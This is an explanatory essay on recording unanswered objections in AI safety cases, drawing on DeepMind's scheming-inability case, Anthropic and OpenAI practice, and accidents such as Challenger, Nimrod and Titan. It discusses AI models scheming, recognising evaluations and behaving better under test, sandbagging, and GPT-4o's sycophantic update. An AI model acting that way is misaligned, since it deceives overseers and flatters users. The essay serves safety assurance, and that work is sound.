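# Recording and Handling Unanswered Objections in AI Safety Cases

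## What a safety case is and when an objection to it counts as unanswered

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should believe that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer normally writes it before a major decision, such as whether to release the system. Someone who did not write it reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and fields such as aerospace, car-making and healthcare use it today.

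Before safety cases, assurance in such industries mostly meant following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened trust in that approach, because a builder could satisfy every rule without assessing overall safety. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) apply the idea of a safety case to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. On their account, a safety case has to argue about outcomes, so a developer who reports running the best available tests must also explain why the results show that the system is safe enough. Until the developer gives a convincing argument, the reader should assume that the system is unsafe.

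Safety cases have spread, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way on whether they work. Most practitioners think they are effective, while critics complain that they give false assurance, partly because the people who write a case usually want it to succeed. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) identify this weakness as confirmation bias and consider sceptical debate the best defence against it. The method they use, Assurance 2.0, therefore records objections in the case itself, where later developers and reviewers can find them.

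### The parts of a safety case

At the head of a safety case stands the top claim, the statement about safety that the rest of the case has to establish. Buhl and colleagues give an illustration for an AI system open to anyone with a free account. They define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. A thin slice of such a case, with biological weapons as the danger, might run like this:

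- Top claim: the system does not pose unacceptable risk in this deployment.
- Reasoning step: a system too weak to cause serious harm even when it tries poses no unacceptable risk, and a system that stays below certain "red lines" of dangerous capability is that weak.
- Subclaim, one for each red line: the system cannot guide a novice through making a biological weapon.
- Evidence: an evaluation report with methods, results and the test script, and a report from outside red-teamers, testers who try to get the system to do harm.
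- Assumption: better prompting and further training will not improve the model by more than a margin that the case already allows for.

Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case with this structure is sound. Such a case depends heavily on the reasoning step, which is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is supported directly by evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A reviewer who doubts such a claim can see the test results and the conclusion but has no stated reasoning to dispute.

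In Assurance 2.0, each step has its own box in a diagram and a written justification. A step may also carry a side claim, a condition on which it depends. In the sketch, the natural side claim is that the red lines cover every route to serious harm. A claim counts as true only when all the subclaims beneath it and any side claim count as true. Otherwise it counts as "unsupported". Suppose the developer has drawn four red lines but has good evidence on only three. The fourth subclaim is then unsupported, and so is the top claim. Assumptions count as true without any support, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues want someone to designate and justify each one.

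These checks show only whether the pieces fit together. People must judge whether each justification deserves belief. The software that goes with Assurance 2.0 treats every step as sound until somebody attaches an objection. A case that nobody has challenged therefore appears as sound as one that has survived a hard review, except that the reviewed case includes a record of refuted objections.

### Three kinds of defeater

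Assurance specialists call such an objection a defeater, meaning a stated reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning may fail. Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) sort defeaters by their target in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*. The subclaim about biological weapons can illustrate each type.

A rebutting defeater gives a reason a claim may be false. For example, an outside tester might report that the released model guided an untrained volunteer through a laboratory procedure, which the developer had thought the model could not do.

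An undermining defeater is a reason a piece of evidence may be unreliable. For example, the grading script may have marked correct answers as wrong, so the model scored lower than it should have.

An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. For example, the test may have measured textbook knowledge accurately, but a novice at the bench mostly needs help with experiments that go wrong, and a question-and-answer test does not measure the ability to give that help. The conclusion would then not follow from the scores, even though they are correct.

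A developer who knows what an objection targets can tell what sort of reply could work. Repairing the script and rerunning the test would answer the objection about grading. The objection about textbook knowledge needs a different test or a more modest claim, because it would still apply after that repair or after ten thousand more questions of the same kind. The tester's report, if it holds up, may require a change to the model itself.

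### What "unanswered" means

An objection stays open until someone refutes it, the developer changes the case or the system so that the objection no longer applies, or the people responsible formally accept it as a residual doubt and explain in writing why the risk is tolerable. A reply such as "we looked into this" does not close it.

Some open objections have not been examined. Bloomfield and colleagues call such an objection a doubt, which can be as vague as a feeling that something is missing. Other objections remain open after a lot of work. For example, a team might spend a month on the worry about textbook knowledge, run a trial with novices, and find the results too scattered to settle it. In both situations, the challenged part of the case becomes unsupported on the diagram, and so does everything that rests on it, up to the top claim.

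But the two situations are different for a decision-maker. An unexamined doubt reveals little about the system, since it may be that nobody had time to look into it. A month of inconclusive work shows that the available methods cannot settle the question, and it may also have changed how likely the objection is to be right. The objection is somewhat weaker if the trial with novices would probably have exposed a dangerous model and did not, but its strength is unchanged if the trial was too small to expose anything.

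An unanswered objection may still be wrong. To confirm a defeater in Assurance 2.0, someone has to build an argument for it, with evidence, and a reviewer has to judge that argument sound. Many objections would not meet this standard, because reviewers sometimes raise one just to draw out an explanation, and some are false alarms. A contested claim is therefore labelled "unsupported", and calling it "false" requires a separate judgment with its own supporting work.

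A developer also cannot treat an objection as refuted because its author failed to prove it. The system is presumed unsafe, so the burden of proof is on the safety case, and an unproven objection can still keep the top claim from being accepted.

Anybody could use this rule to delay a deployment with one vague sentence, but only until someone investigates the doubt and the developer dismisses it as unwarranted. People must also judge whether a defeater, even a true one, matters to the part of the case it challenges. Objections that stay open for a long time are a harder problem. Bloomfield and colleagues expect defeaters to be transient: they are active while people are developing or probing a case, until someone fixes the flaw or refutes the objection. That expectation probably suits a braking system better than an AI model, where an objection may concern something that nobody yet knows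 how to measure.

### Safety cases at AI developers in late 2026

One of the more explicit public examples comes from Google DeepMind. In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at the company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. An outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), sets out the argument in two branches. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what setting it is in. Findings in the literature and DeepMind's own threat modelling support that branch. The other branch is that the model falls short on stealth or on awareness, and here the support comes from evaluations on proxy tasks. With H for severe harm,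 S for stealth and A for awareness, the form is:

H requires S and A. The model lacks S or lacks A. Therefore the model cannot bring about H.

The argument's structure shows which objections matter most. Proof that the stealth tests were too easy does not defeat the argument if the evidence on awareness is good. An objection to the opening premise is more serious. If a moderately stealthy model could do severe harm where nobody watches closely, then careful measurements showing that a model is only moderately stealthy do little to establish that it is safe.

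Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. Claim 3 is that severe and pervasive misalignment which Anthropic does not know about is "very unlikely". Its four subclaims are more cautious, with wordings such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, so a weakness they share would be an undercutting defeater. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes a candidate, which is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

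METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, also reviewed one section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, and made no redactions. The review meets the practice's requirement that the reviewer be someone other than the writer, but reviewers who see only the report cannot check the evidence behind it.

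In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI says it believes structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Ideally, it writes, this documentation would meet the standard of a safety case. For now OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and it concedes that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It is still writing the framework that would codify the practice.

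The guidelines give objections a formal place, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Once the safety documentation is complete, another staff member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond to the report. The documentation then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, such as a newly found security vulnerability, the company must start a plan to pause all affected runs. 卜 also says the company must track whether models recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

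OpenAI is still putting these guidelines into effect and expects to revise them, so they show what the company intends more than what it does. They also require only that objections be answered, not that they be resolved. A training team could answer a dissent report at length and leave its main objection open, and the outcome would then depend on whether one of the senior leaders was worried enough to use a veto. Work on safety cases at the company has also been disrupted. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The letter mentions that Wang had co-led the company's safety cases program.

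The guidelines partly address one complaint from assurance specialists. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases tend to appear at the end, to justify deploying a finished model, whereas in older industries the case begins with the design and lasts until the system goes out of service. The guidelines require a team to produce documentation before it continues training, which is earlier than deployment and lets people object while the model is still comparatively easy to change.

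### An invented example case

Suppose that a developer wants its engineers to use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code by itself, on the company's internal software. The top claim of its safety case is that the agent is safe enough for this use under the company's current monitoring, and the main evidence is that the agent behaved well in a large set of tests. A reviewer objects that the agent may recognise tests and behave better in them than at work. This objection is an undercutting defeater because, even if the test records are accurate, it gives a reason to doubt the inference from the agent's behaviour in tests to its behaviour at work. More tests of the same kind would not answer the objection, because the agent might recognise those too. Nobody at the company has investigated it yet.

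## Objections ignored before accidents, and objections overruled without harm

A developer with an open objection, like the one to the invented coding agent, has to decide whether to go ahead. People who run aircraft, spacecraft and submersibles have often faced that decision, and after a few fatal accidents official investigators reconstructed how they made it. OpenAI published its own account of a much milder failure. NASA has also launched crews over experts' objections and brought them home safely, and those flights matter just as much in judging how much weight to give an open objection.

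### The hazards left open on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry's report, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* (2009), concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct.

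BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the aircraft's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence completed it in 2005. BAE had listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73, but it had not assessed the hazard properly, and it handed the work over with H73 marked both "Open" and "Unclassified". In all, BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, with some hazards in both groups. For many of these, it offered only a vague recommendation for further work.

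Haddon-Cave's summary names no individual who protested about H73. The doubt appeared as a line in a list, and the people who should have asked about it did not read the list. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

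The ministry's team eventually reviewed the outstanding hazards and classed H73 as "Tolerable", which on paper turned an open objection into a residual doubt. Haddon-Cave judged that the team had no realistic basis for the classification and that the hazard was plainly not tolerable. A reader who saw only the final status would have thought H73 was closer to being resolved than in 2004, when the list at least showed that nobody had finished the analysis.

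*The Nimrod Review* recounts that a team reviewing the fleet's airworthiness had already warned in 1998 of low manning, declining experience and general overstretch. In November 2004 a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod. The 1998 warning was probably too general to lead anyone to a particular duct, but the rupture was specific, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a "wake up call". He attributed the failure to act to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case therefore treated it as paperwork. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) also describes a culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions.

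He believed that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. Nobody can test that claim, but it is fairly easy to accept because the danger was fuel close to a very hot pipe, in a bay with no fire suppression, and BAE already had an entry for it.

### The teleconference before Challenger

Named individuals argued for hours against launching the space shuttle Challenger. It broke apart shortly after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped because a pair of rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters.

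The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in 1986 that doubts about those joints were several years old. Since 1982 NASA had listed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After the first of two seals failed on a 1985 flight, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone dealt with the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall centre, then waived the constraint six times in a row. The senior officials who approved launches knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Mulloy's project also did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it did not file the anomaly reports that would have gone to them.

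On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared the effect to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. If the first ring moved too slowly, the joint might open so far that the second ring could not seal either.

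Thiokol raised this with NASA in a teleconference that began at 8:45 that evening. The engineers had prepared charts, some handwritten, and their main evidence was a flight in January 1985, when the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet. After that flight, Boisjoly had found grease blackened "just like coal" between the rings, a sign that gas had blown past the first one. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the conclusion that the launch should wait until the rings were at 53°F or warmer.

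NASA's managers disputed the reasoning. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also shown soot past a ring, so temperature might not be the cause. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked. He had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber recovered its shape, but could say only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old rules. He may also have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

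Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw he was getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers. When the call resumed, Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, read out a rationale for launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it.

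The managers had a technical answer. A ring with large pieces cut out of it had still sealed in tests, so they reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much material as on the worst flight so far and still seal. If the first ring failed, they argued, the second was in position to take over. The erosion margin answered part of the objection, since a slow ring erodes more. Boisjoly's point about the second ring remained unanswered, because that ring's ability to seal in the cold was part of the dispute. Thiokol conceded that the data were inconclusive. Under the definition used for safety cases, the objection was still open when the company recommended launch.

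Boisjoly and Lund both testified that the burden of proof was reversed that night. Normally a contractor had to show NASA that its hardware was ready to fly. This time, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he noticed the reversal only some days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have proved the seals would fail, because five of them held on launch day. The engineers were right that cold made failure more likely, but no test could have shown that it was certain.

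Witnesses disagreed about how much pressure NASA had applied. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Hardy said anyone who wanted to speak could, and Mason testified that Hardy's remark that he was "appalled" had made little difference to him. The Commission still concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Its criticism of the procedure would apply even if the managers had been honestly persuaded, because the engineers who raised the objection had no say in whether the answer was good enough, and Boisjoly did not see the final chart until the next day.

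Mulloy and Reinartz also did not pass the objection up the launch approval chain. Around midnight they telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about rough seas where ships were due to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. At five in the morning they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the matter was settled. Lucas, who was not in that chain, did not pass this on. Mulloy still maintained afterwards that it had been an issue for his own level "that had been resolved". General Kutyna, a member of the Commission, replied that if people had argued for two hours over whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

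Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. People say such things more readily after an accident, but the Commission also thought it "highly unlikely" that officials who knew all the facts would have gone ahead. The readiness paperwork they received for the flight was several inches thick but never mentioned the O-ring problem.

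### David Lochridge and the Titan submersible

The American company OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible with a carbon fibre hull glued to titanium ends. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded more than 3,300 metres down, killing all five people on board, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was the pilot.

David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, had set out his objections in a January 2018 report on the quality of the vessel. According to court papers he filed later that year, he wanted OceanGate to scan the hull for hidden flaws before anybody dived in it. The company planned to rely instead on sensors that would detect the sound of the fibres cracking. Lochridge argued that they might give warning only milliseconds before the hull collapsed. He also objected that the maker had certified the viewport for just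 1,300 metres, about a third of the intended depth.

Rush heard these concerns, and the company dismissed Lochridge. Lochridge later told investigators that he lost his job for raising them, Michigan Public (2025) reported, and he testified that an accident had been "inevitable". The Marine Technology Society, a professional body, also wrote to OceanGate, in a letter dated 27 March 2018. That letter and a quality inspection report are among the exhibits in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible* collection. Deliso (2025) wrote in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* that Rush received repeated warnings about the danger.

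A 2018 whistleblower complaint took the matter to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, which did not investigate in time and coordinated poorly with the Coast Guard. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls this a missed opportunity, since early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up the Titanic expeditions. The report also lists the company's treatment of staff among the direct causes of the accident. OceanGate had dismissed senior staff and let others fear dismissal, which discouraged employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. The dismissals therefore removed people who had objected and probably also kept some later objections from being written down.

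Lochridge only partly predicted the implosion. The particular flaws he worried about in 2018 were in Titan's first hull, which OceanGate damaged and then withdrew from service in 2019. They cannot have caused the accident, because the hull that failed was a second one, built in 2021. But his complaint about how the company checked its hulls remained relevant. The U.S. Coast Guard found that OceanGate had relied too heavily on the monitoring system and then failed to analyse its data properly.

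The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated alongside the Coast Guard, concluded that OceanGate's engineering process had produced a hull with "multiple anomalies", according to ABC News' *NTSB blames OceanGate's 'inadequate engineering process' for Titan implosion in final report* (2025). Fatimah (2025) reported in *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* that OceanGate did not know the hull was damaged. Yet several witnesses told the Coast Guard that they had heard the hull crackling during dives. If OceanGate had kept a list of objections, an entry about flaws in the first hull would have looked closed when that hull went out of service in 2019, but an entry about relying on sensors instead of inspection would have remained open for the second hull.

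### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed bad ideas, encouraged anger and urged people towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and, in early May, published an account of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

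Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in a trial seemed to like it. But some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, as this kind of flattery is called, that could have confirmed or dismissed their impression. It relied on the favourable results and released the new version, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

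The testers were in a position similar to Boisjoly's, though with far less at stake. They had noticed something in the product itself that they could not quantify. The figures on the other side were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because people often enjoy flattery, at least for a few days. A trial that measured what users liked would have come out well whether or not the testers were right. Their unease was in effect an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the trial's good results were evidence against their concern.

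OpenAI said it would let such concerns block future releases even when the measurements looked good. This is a sensible change, but the company still has to decide how strong a tester's unease must be to block a release. Presumably some testers feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine, and the account covers only one update that did not.

### Two missions that flew over objections

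In 2003 a piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and broke a hole in its wing, and the crew of seven died on re-entry. Three years later NASA was preparing Discovery for STS-121, the second shuttle flight since the accident. Engineers had removed one large source of loose foam but had not yet redesigned the ice frost ramps, foam wedges that keep ice off the brackets along the tank. Pieces of these ramps could still break away.

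At the readiness review in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to support the launch of the shuttle Discovery and recorded their objections in the flight's readiness documents. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, heard the arguments and decided to fly. He accepted that foam might damage the shuttle beyond repair, but reasoned that the crew could then stay on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them, so the main risk was to the vehicle and the programme. He also thought that a long delay would create dangerous schedule pressure later. Scolese and O'Connor still did not favour launching, but they did not appeal, because they too thought the crew could take refuge on the station. Discovery took off on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July.

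Griffin handled the objection very differently from the managers of Challenger, and his procedure would have been better even if the flight had gone wrong. He had the authority to decide, and he heard the objection from the people who held it. Nobody asked them to change their minds so that the paperwork would show agreement. Griffin accepted that foam might hit the shuttle and explained why the crew would probably survive, which made the foam a residual doubt in the proper sense. His reasoning could have failed, since it depended on the crew finding any damage in orbit and on a rescue shuttle being ready in time, but other people could examine those conditions before launch.

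The dispute over Artemis II was about the heat shield on its Orion capsule. In 2022 NASA sent an Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew, on Artemis I, and its shield came back with charred material missing in more than a hundred places. NASA's engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the material during re-entry and cracked it. The Artemis II capsule already had the same kind of shield. NASA decided to keep it and change the re-entry path so that the shield would spend less time in the conditions that caused the cracking.

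Charles Camarda, a former shuttle astronaut who had researched heat shields, objected publicly that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to predict how the shield would behave on a new path. His objection was another undercutting defeater. NASA reviewed the evidence again and went ahead. Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 and brought them back safely.

Their return is some evidence for NASA's forecast, but the condition of the shield is better evidence, because a shield can lose far more material than expected and still protect the capsule, as the one on Artemis I did.

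### Why these cases cannot show how often objectors are right

Reading only accident reports gives the impression that engineers who object are usually right, partly because investigators with legal powers collect faxes, handwritten charts and inspection reports after a disaster, and question everyone who was in the room. An engineer may have objected just as strongly before a routine flight, but nobody investigates afterwards, so the objection stays in a file or in the memory of a few colleagues. STS-121 is an exception because the head of NASA publicly overruled two of his most senior officials.

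A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 launches, and somebody formally objects to 100 of them. Three of those 100 fail, as do two of the other 900. Inquiries into the five failures would find an ignored objection in three of them, or 60%, even though 97 of the 100 launches with an objection went well. The objections were still informative, because the launches that drew them failed 3% of the time, against about 0.2% for the rest, making them more than thirteen times as likely to fail. The five inquiries alone would not provide enough information to calculate either rate.

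The Challenger engineers had a version of this problem in their own data. During the teleconference, participants compared only the flights on which gas had damaged or passed the O-rings, and left out the others because nothing had gone wrong on them. They saw no clear link with temperature, since one of the flights they compared was cold and another warm. The link became plain when investigators later included the undamaged flights, which contained much of the evidence. All four flights at 63°F or below had shown damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

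To find out how often dissenters are right, a researcher would have to start with objections rather than accidents, collecting every formal dissent an organisation received over some period and recording what each one predicted before looking at outcomes. The results would still be hard to interpret, because when managers accept an objection and change the design, no one can observe whether the original design would have failed. The share of objections that managers accept doesn't show how often objectors were right, since it measures how persuasive they were or how cautious the managers were. At a company like OceanGate, the records would also contain too few objections because people feared for their jobs.

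Serious objections can also be hard to pick out of a list, as they were with the Nimrod. BAE had left 40% of the hazards open, and the one that destroyed an aircraft had the same "Open" label as the rest. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases of that time tended to treat minor and catastrophic hazards alike, so even someone who read the entries could easily miss the important ones.

If a mission succeeds after managers overrule an objection, that does not prove the objector wrong. Almost no serious objector says that disaster is certain. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of losing a spacecraft at one in 20, while the managers put it at one in 200. The engineer then gives a safe return a 95% chance and the managers give it 99.5%, so a single success is very weak evidence about who is right. Even if the engineer is right, there is about an even chance that the first thirteen flights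 will all return safely.

Managers in all three fatal cases had a run of successes behind them. Mulloy cited 24 shuttle flights, the Nimrod had been in service for more than 30 years, and Titan was on the dive that OceanGate numbered 88. Such a record is evidence only about similar conditions, and none of the earlier shuttle launches had been nearly as cold. It is also weaker evidence when the successes include signs of trouble, such as black grease between the O-rings, fuel leaks, or crackling from a hull. Managers took these as proof that the system could cope, but they could equally have taken them as showing how close it had come to failing.

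The same caution would apply to the invented coding agent. Suppose the developer overrules the reviewer, and the agent then works for six months without an incident. That record would count against the objection only if the agent had real opportunities to misbehave in those months and the company's monitoring would have caught any misbehavior.

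## Finding objections and getting them into the register

The objection to the invented coding agent was raised only because one reviewer happened to think of it. To depend less on luck, a developer can search for objections in several places and enter them in an objection register, a list of every objection to the safety case with its status, owner and history. It makes sense to start with the easiest search, which the people who wrote the case can do themselves, so that outside reviewers don't use their limited time on flaws anyone could have found.

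### A claim-by-claim search by the authors

The people writing a safety case go through it one box at a time, looking for rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters. Chemical engineers do something similar in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), where they apply a fixed set of guidewords, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", to each part of a plant to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests going through a safety case in the same way, covering every claim, item of evidence, assumption and deliberate simplification.

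An author who applies the word "more" to the coding agent's test record might notice that the agent will have more permissions at work than it had in the tests. With "less", the author might notice that people will watch the agent less closely. With "other than", the author might notice that engineers may run a different version of the model from the one tested. Somebody could check which version will run in an afternoon.

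Barrett and colleagues also list prompts for a fault they call pathological coherence, where a case seems coherent only because someone left out the awkward parts. One prompt covers whether the case represents dissenting experts or has "smoothed away" their views, and another covers whether the argument works only because its authors drew the system's boundary too narrowly. The researchers tried their wider method by simulating a decision at a fictional robotics company that wanted a coding agent to write product code. The exercise led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They did not compare the guidewords with an ordinary careful reading, so it is unclear how many extra objections using them would produce.

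Reviewers can find many objections simply by reading the case. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six reviewers each read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. Their combined notes contained many of the problems they later worked out in detail, and the reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance had spotted more of them. At the end they went back to the notes and found a few significant points that nobody had developed. One was that the case treated scheming as an ability a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part. Without the notes, the team would probably have forgotten these points, which is a good reason to enter a doubt in the register as soon as someone has it.

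Authors can also find a flaw and then judge it too leniently. DeepMind's authors published several defeaters to their own argument but still expected it to hold for the near future. The reviewers objected that the authors had neither estimated the risks these defeaters posed nor explained why the risks were acceptable. The defeaters were therefore still open objections, though the authors seem to have treated them as residual doubts.

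### Counter-cases and the outside review of DeepMind's argument

A list of defeaters leaves the decision-maker to work out how much they matter in combination. Someone can do that work by writing a counter-case, which is a structured argument that the system is not safe enough, or that the safety case does not show it is. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wrote three counter-cases.

They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London, and published their findings in April 2026. Each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, hoping this would counter the authors' confirmation bias.

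The team studied safety-case methods and read the case independently, then examined its scope and checked its logic. Two members each took one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. The team built a model of the system the case seemed to cover, brainstormed ways it could lead to severe harm, and developed four of them. Members then split up to look for counterexamples, read the literature DeepMind had cited, and weigh its test results. They wrote the counter-cases last.

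Some of their findings were basic. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment or had written it as research. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", which could have meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The abstract described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, but the top claim was that it "could not" cause severe harm at all. DeepMind could probably have cleared up most of this in a few days if somebody had asked before publication.

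The most damaging objection was to the premise that an AI would need the stealth of the best humans to cause severe harm. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. The reviewers considered this an intuitive analogy with little evidence behind it and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million. In both cases, a single change reached an important system without expert concealment because ordinary controls failed.

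Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so strictly it does not refute the premise. The CrowdStrike failure exceeded the threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, while its case was about sabotage. This reply is fairly weak, because a misaligned model could make a harmful change that looks like a mistake, and because the top claim covered severe harm of every kind.

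One of the team's scenarios applies almost directly to the invented coding agent. An engineer lets a coding assistant work on systems close to live ones. The assistant submits a change with a plausible summary, the automated checks pass, a colleague approves the change, and the new settings later cause a cascading failure among Google's cloud customers. Stealth would help the assistant, but this could happen without stealth or misalignment. The reviewers thought the scenario moderately plausible unless DeepMind had further safeguards. The invented company would record this as a new entry in its register, because proof that the agent cannot recognise tests would not answer it.

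The first counter-case was about the tests. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Its tests of situational awareness were narrow, and its stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggested.

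In another counter-case, the reviewers challenged the comparison between an AI system and a human employee. They argued that an AI system works faster, its copies can all fail in the same way, and it can produce more than people can check. The people checking may also grow tired of alerts or trust the machine too much. The remaining counter-case was that product tests alone can never justify deploying something that could cause severe harm. In aviation and nuclear power, assessors also examine the organisation and its working processes. That argument would apply to nearly any AI safety case built mainly on evaluations, and the reviewers accepted that the gaps they found reflected the state of the whole field. It is therefore less useful to someone deciding about one model than the earlier counter-case about tests, which DeepMind could act on directly.

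The review had two serious limits. First, the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, except when it explained what it meant by the top claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They therefore spent time building things DeepMind may already have had, such as a model of the system. They noted that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. Second, they completed only one round and had no reply from DeepMind to test, so the counter-cases are best treated as open objections.

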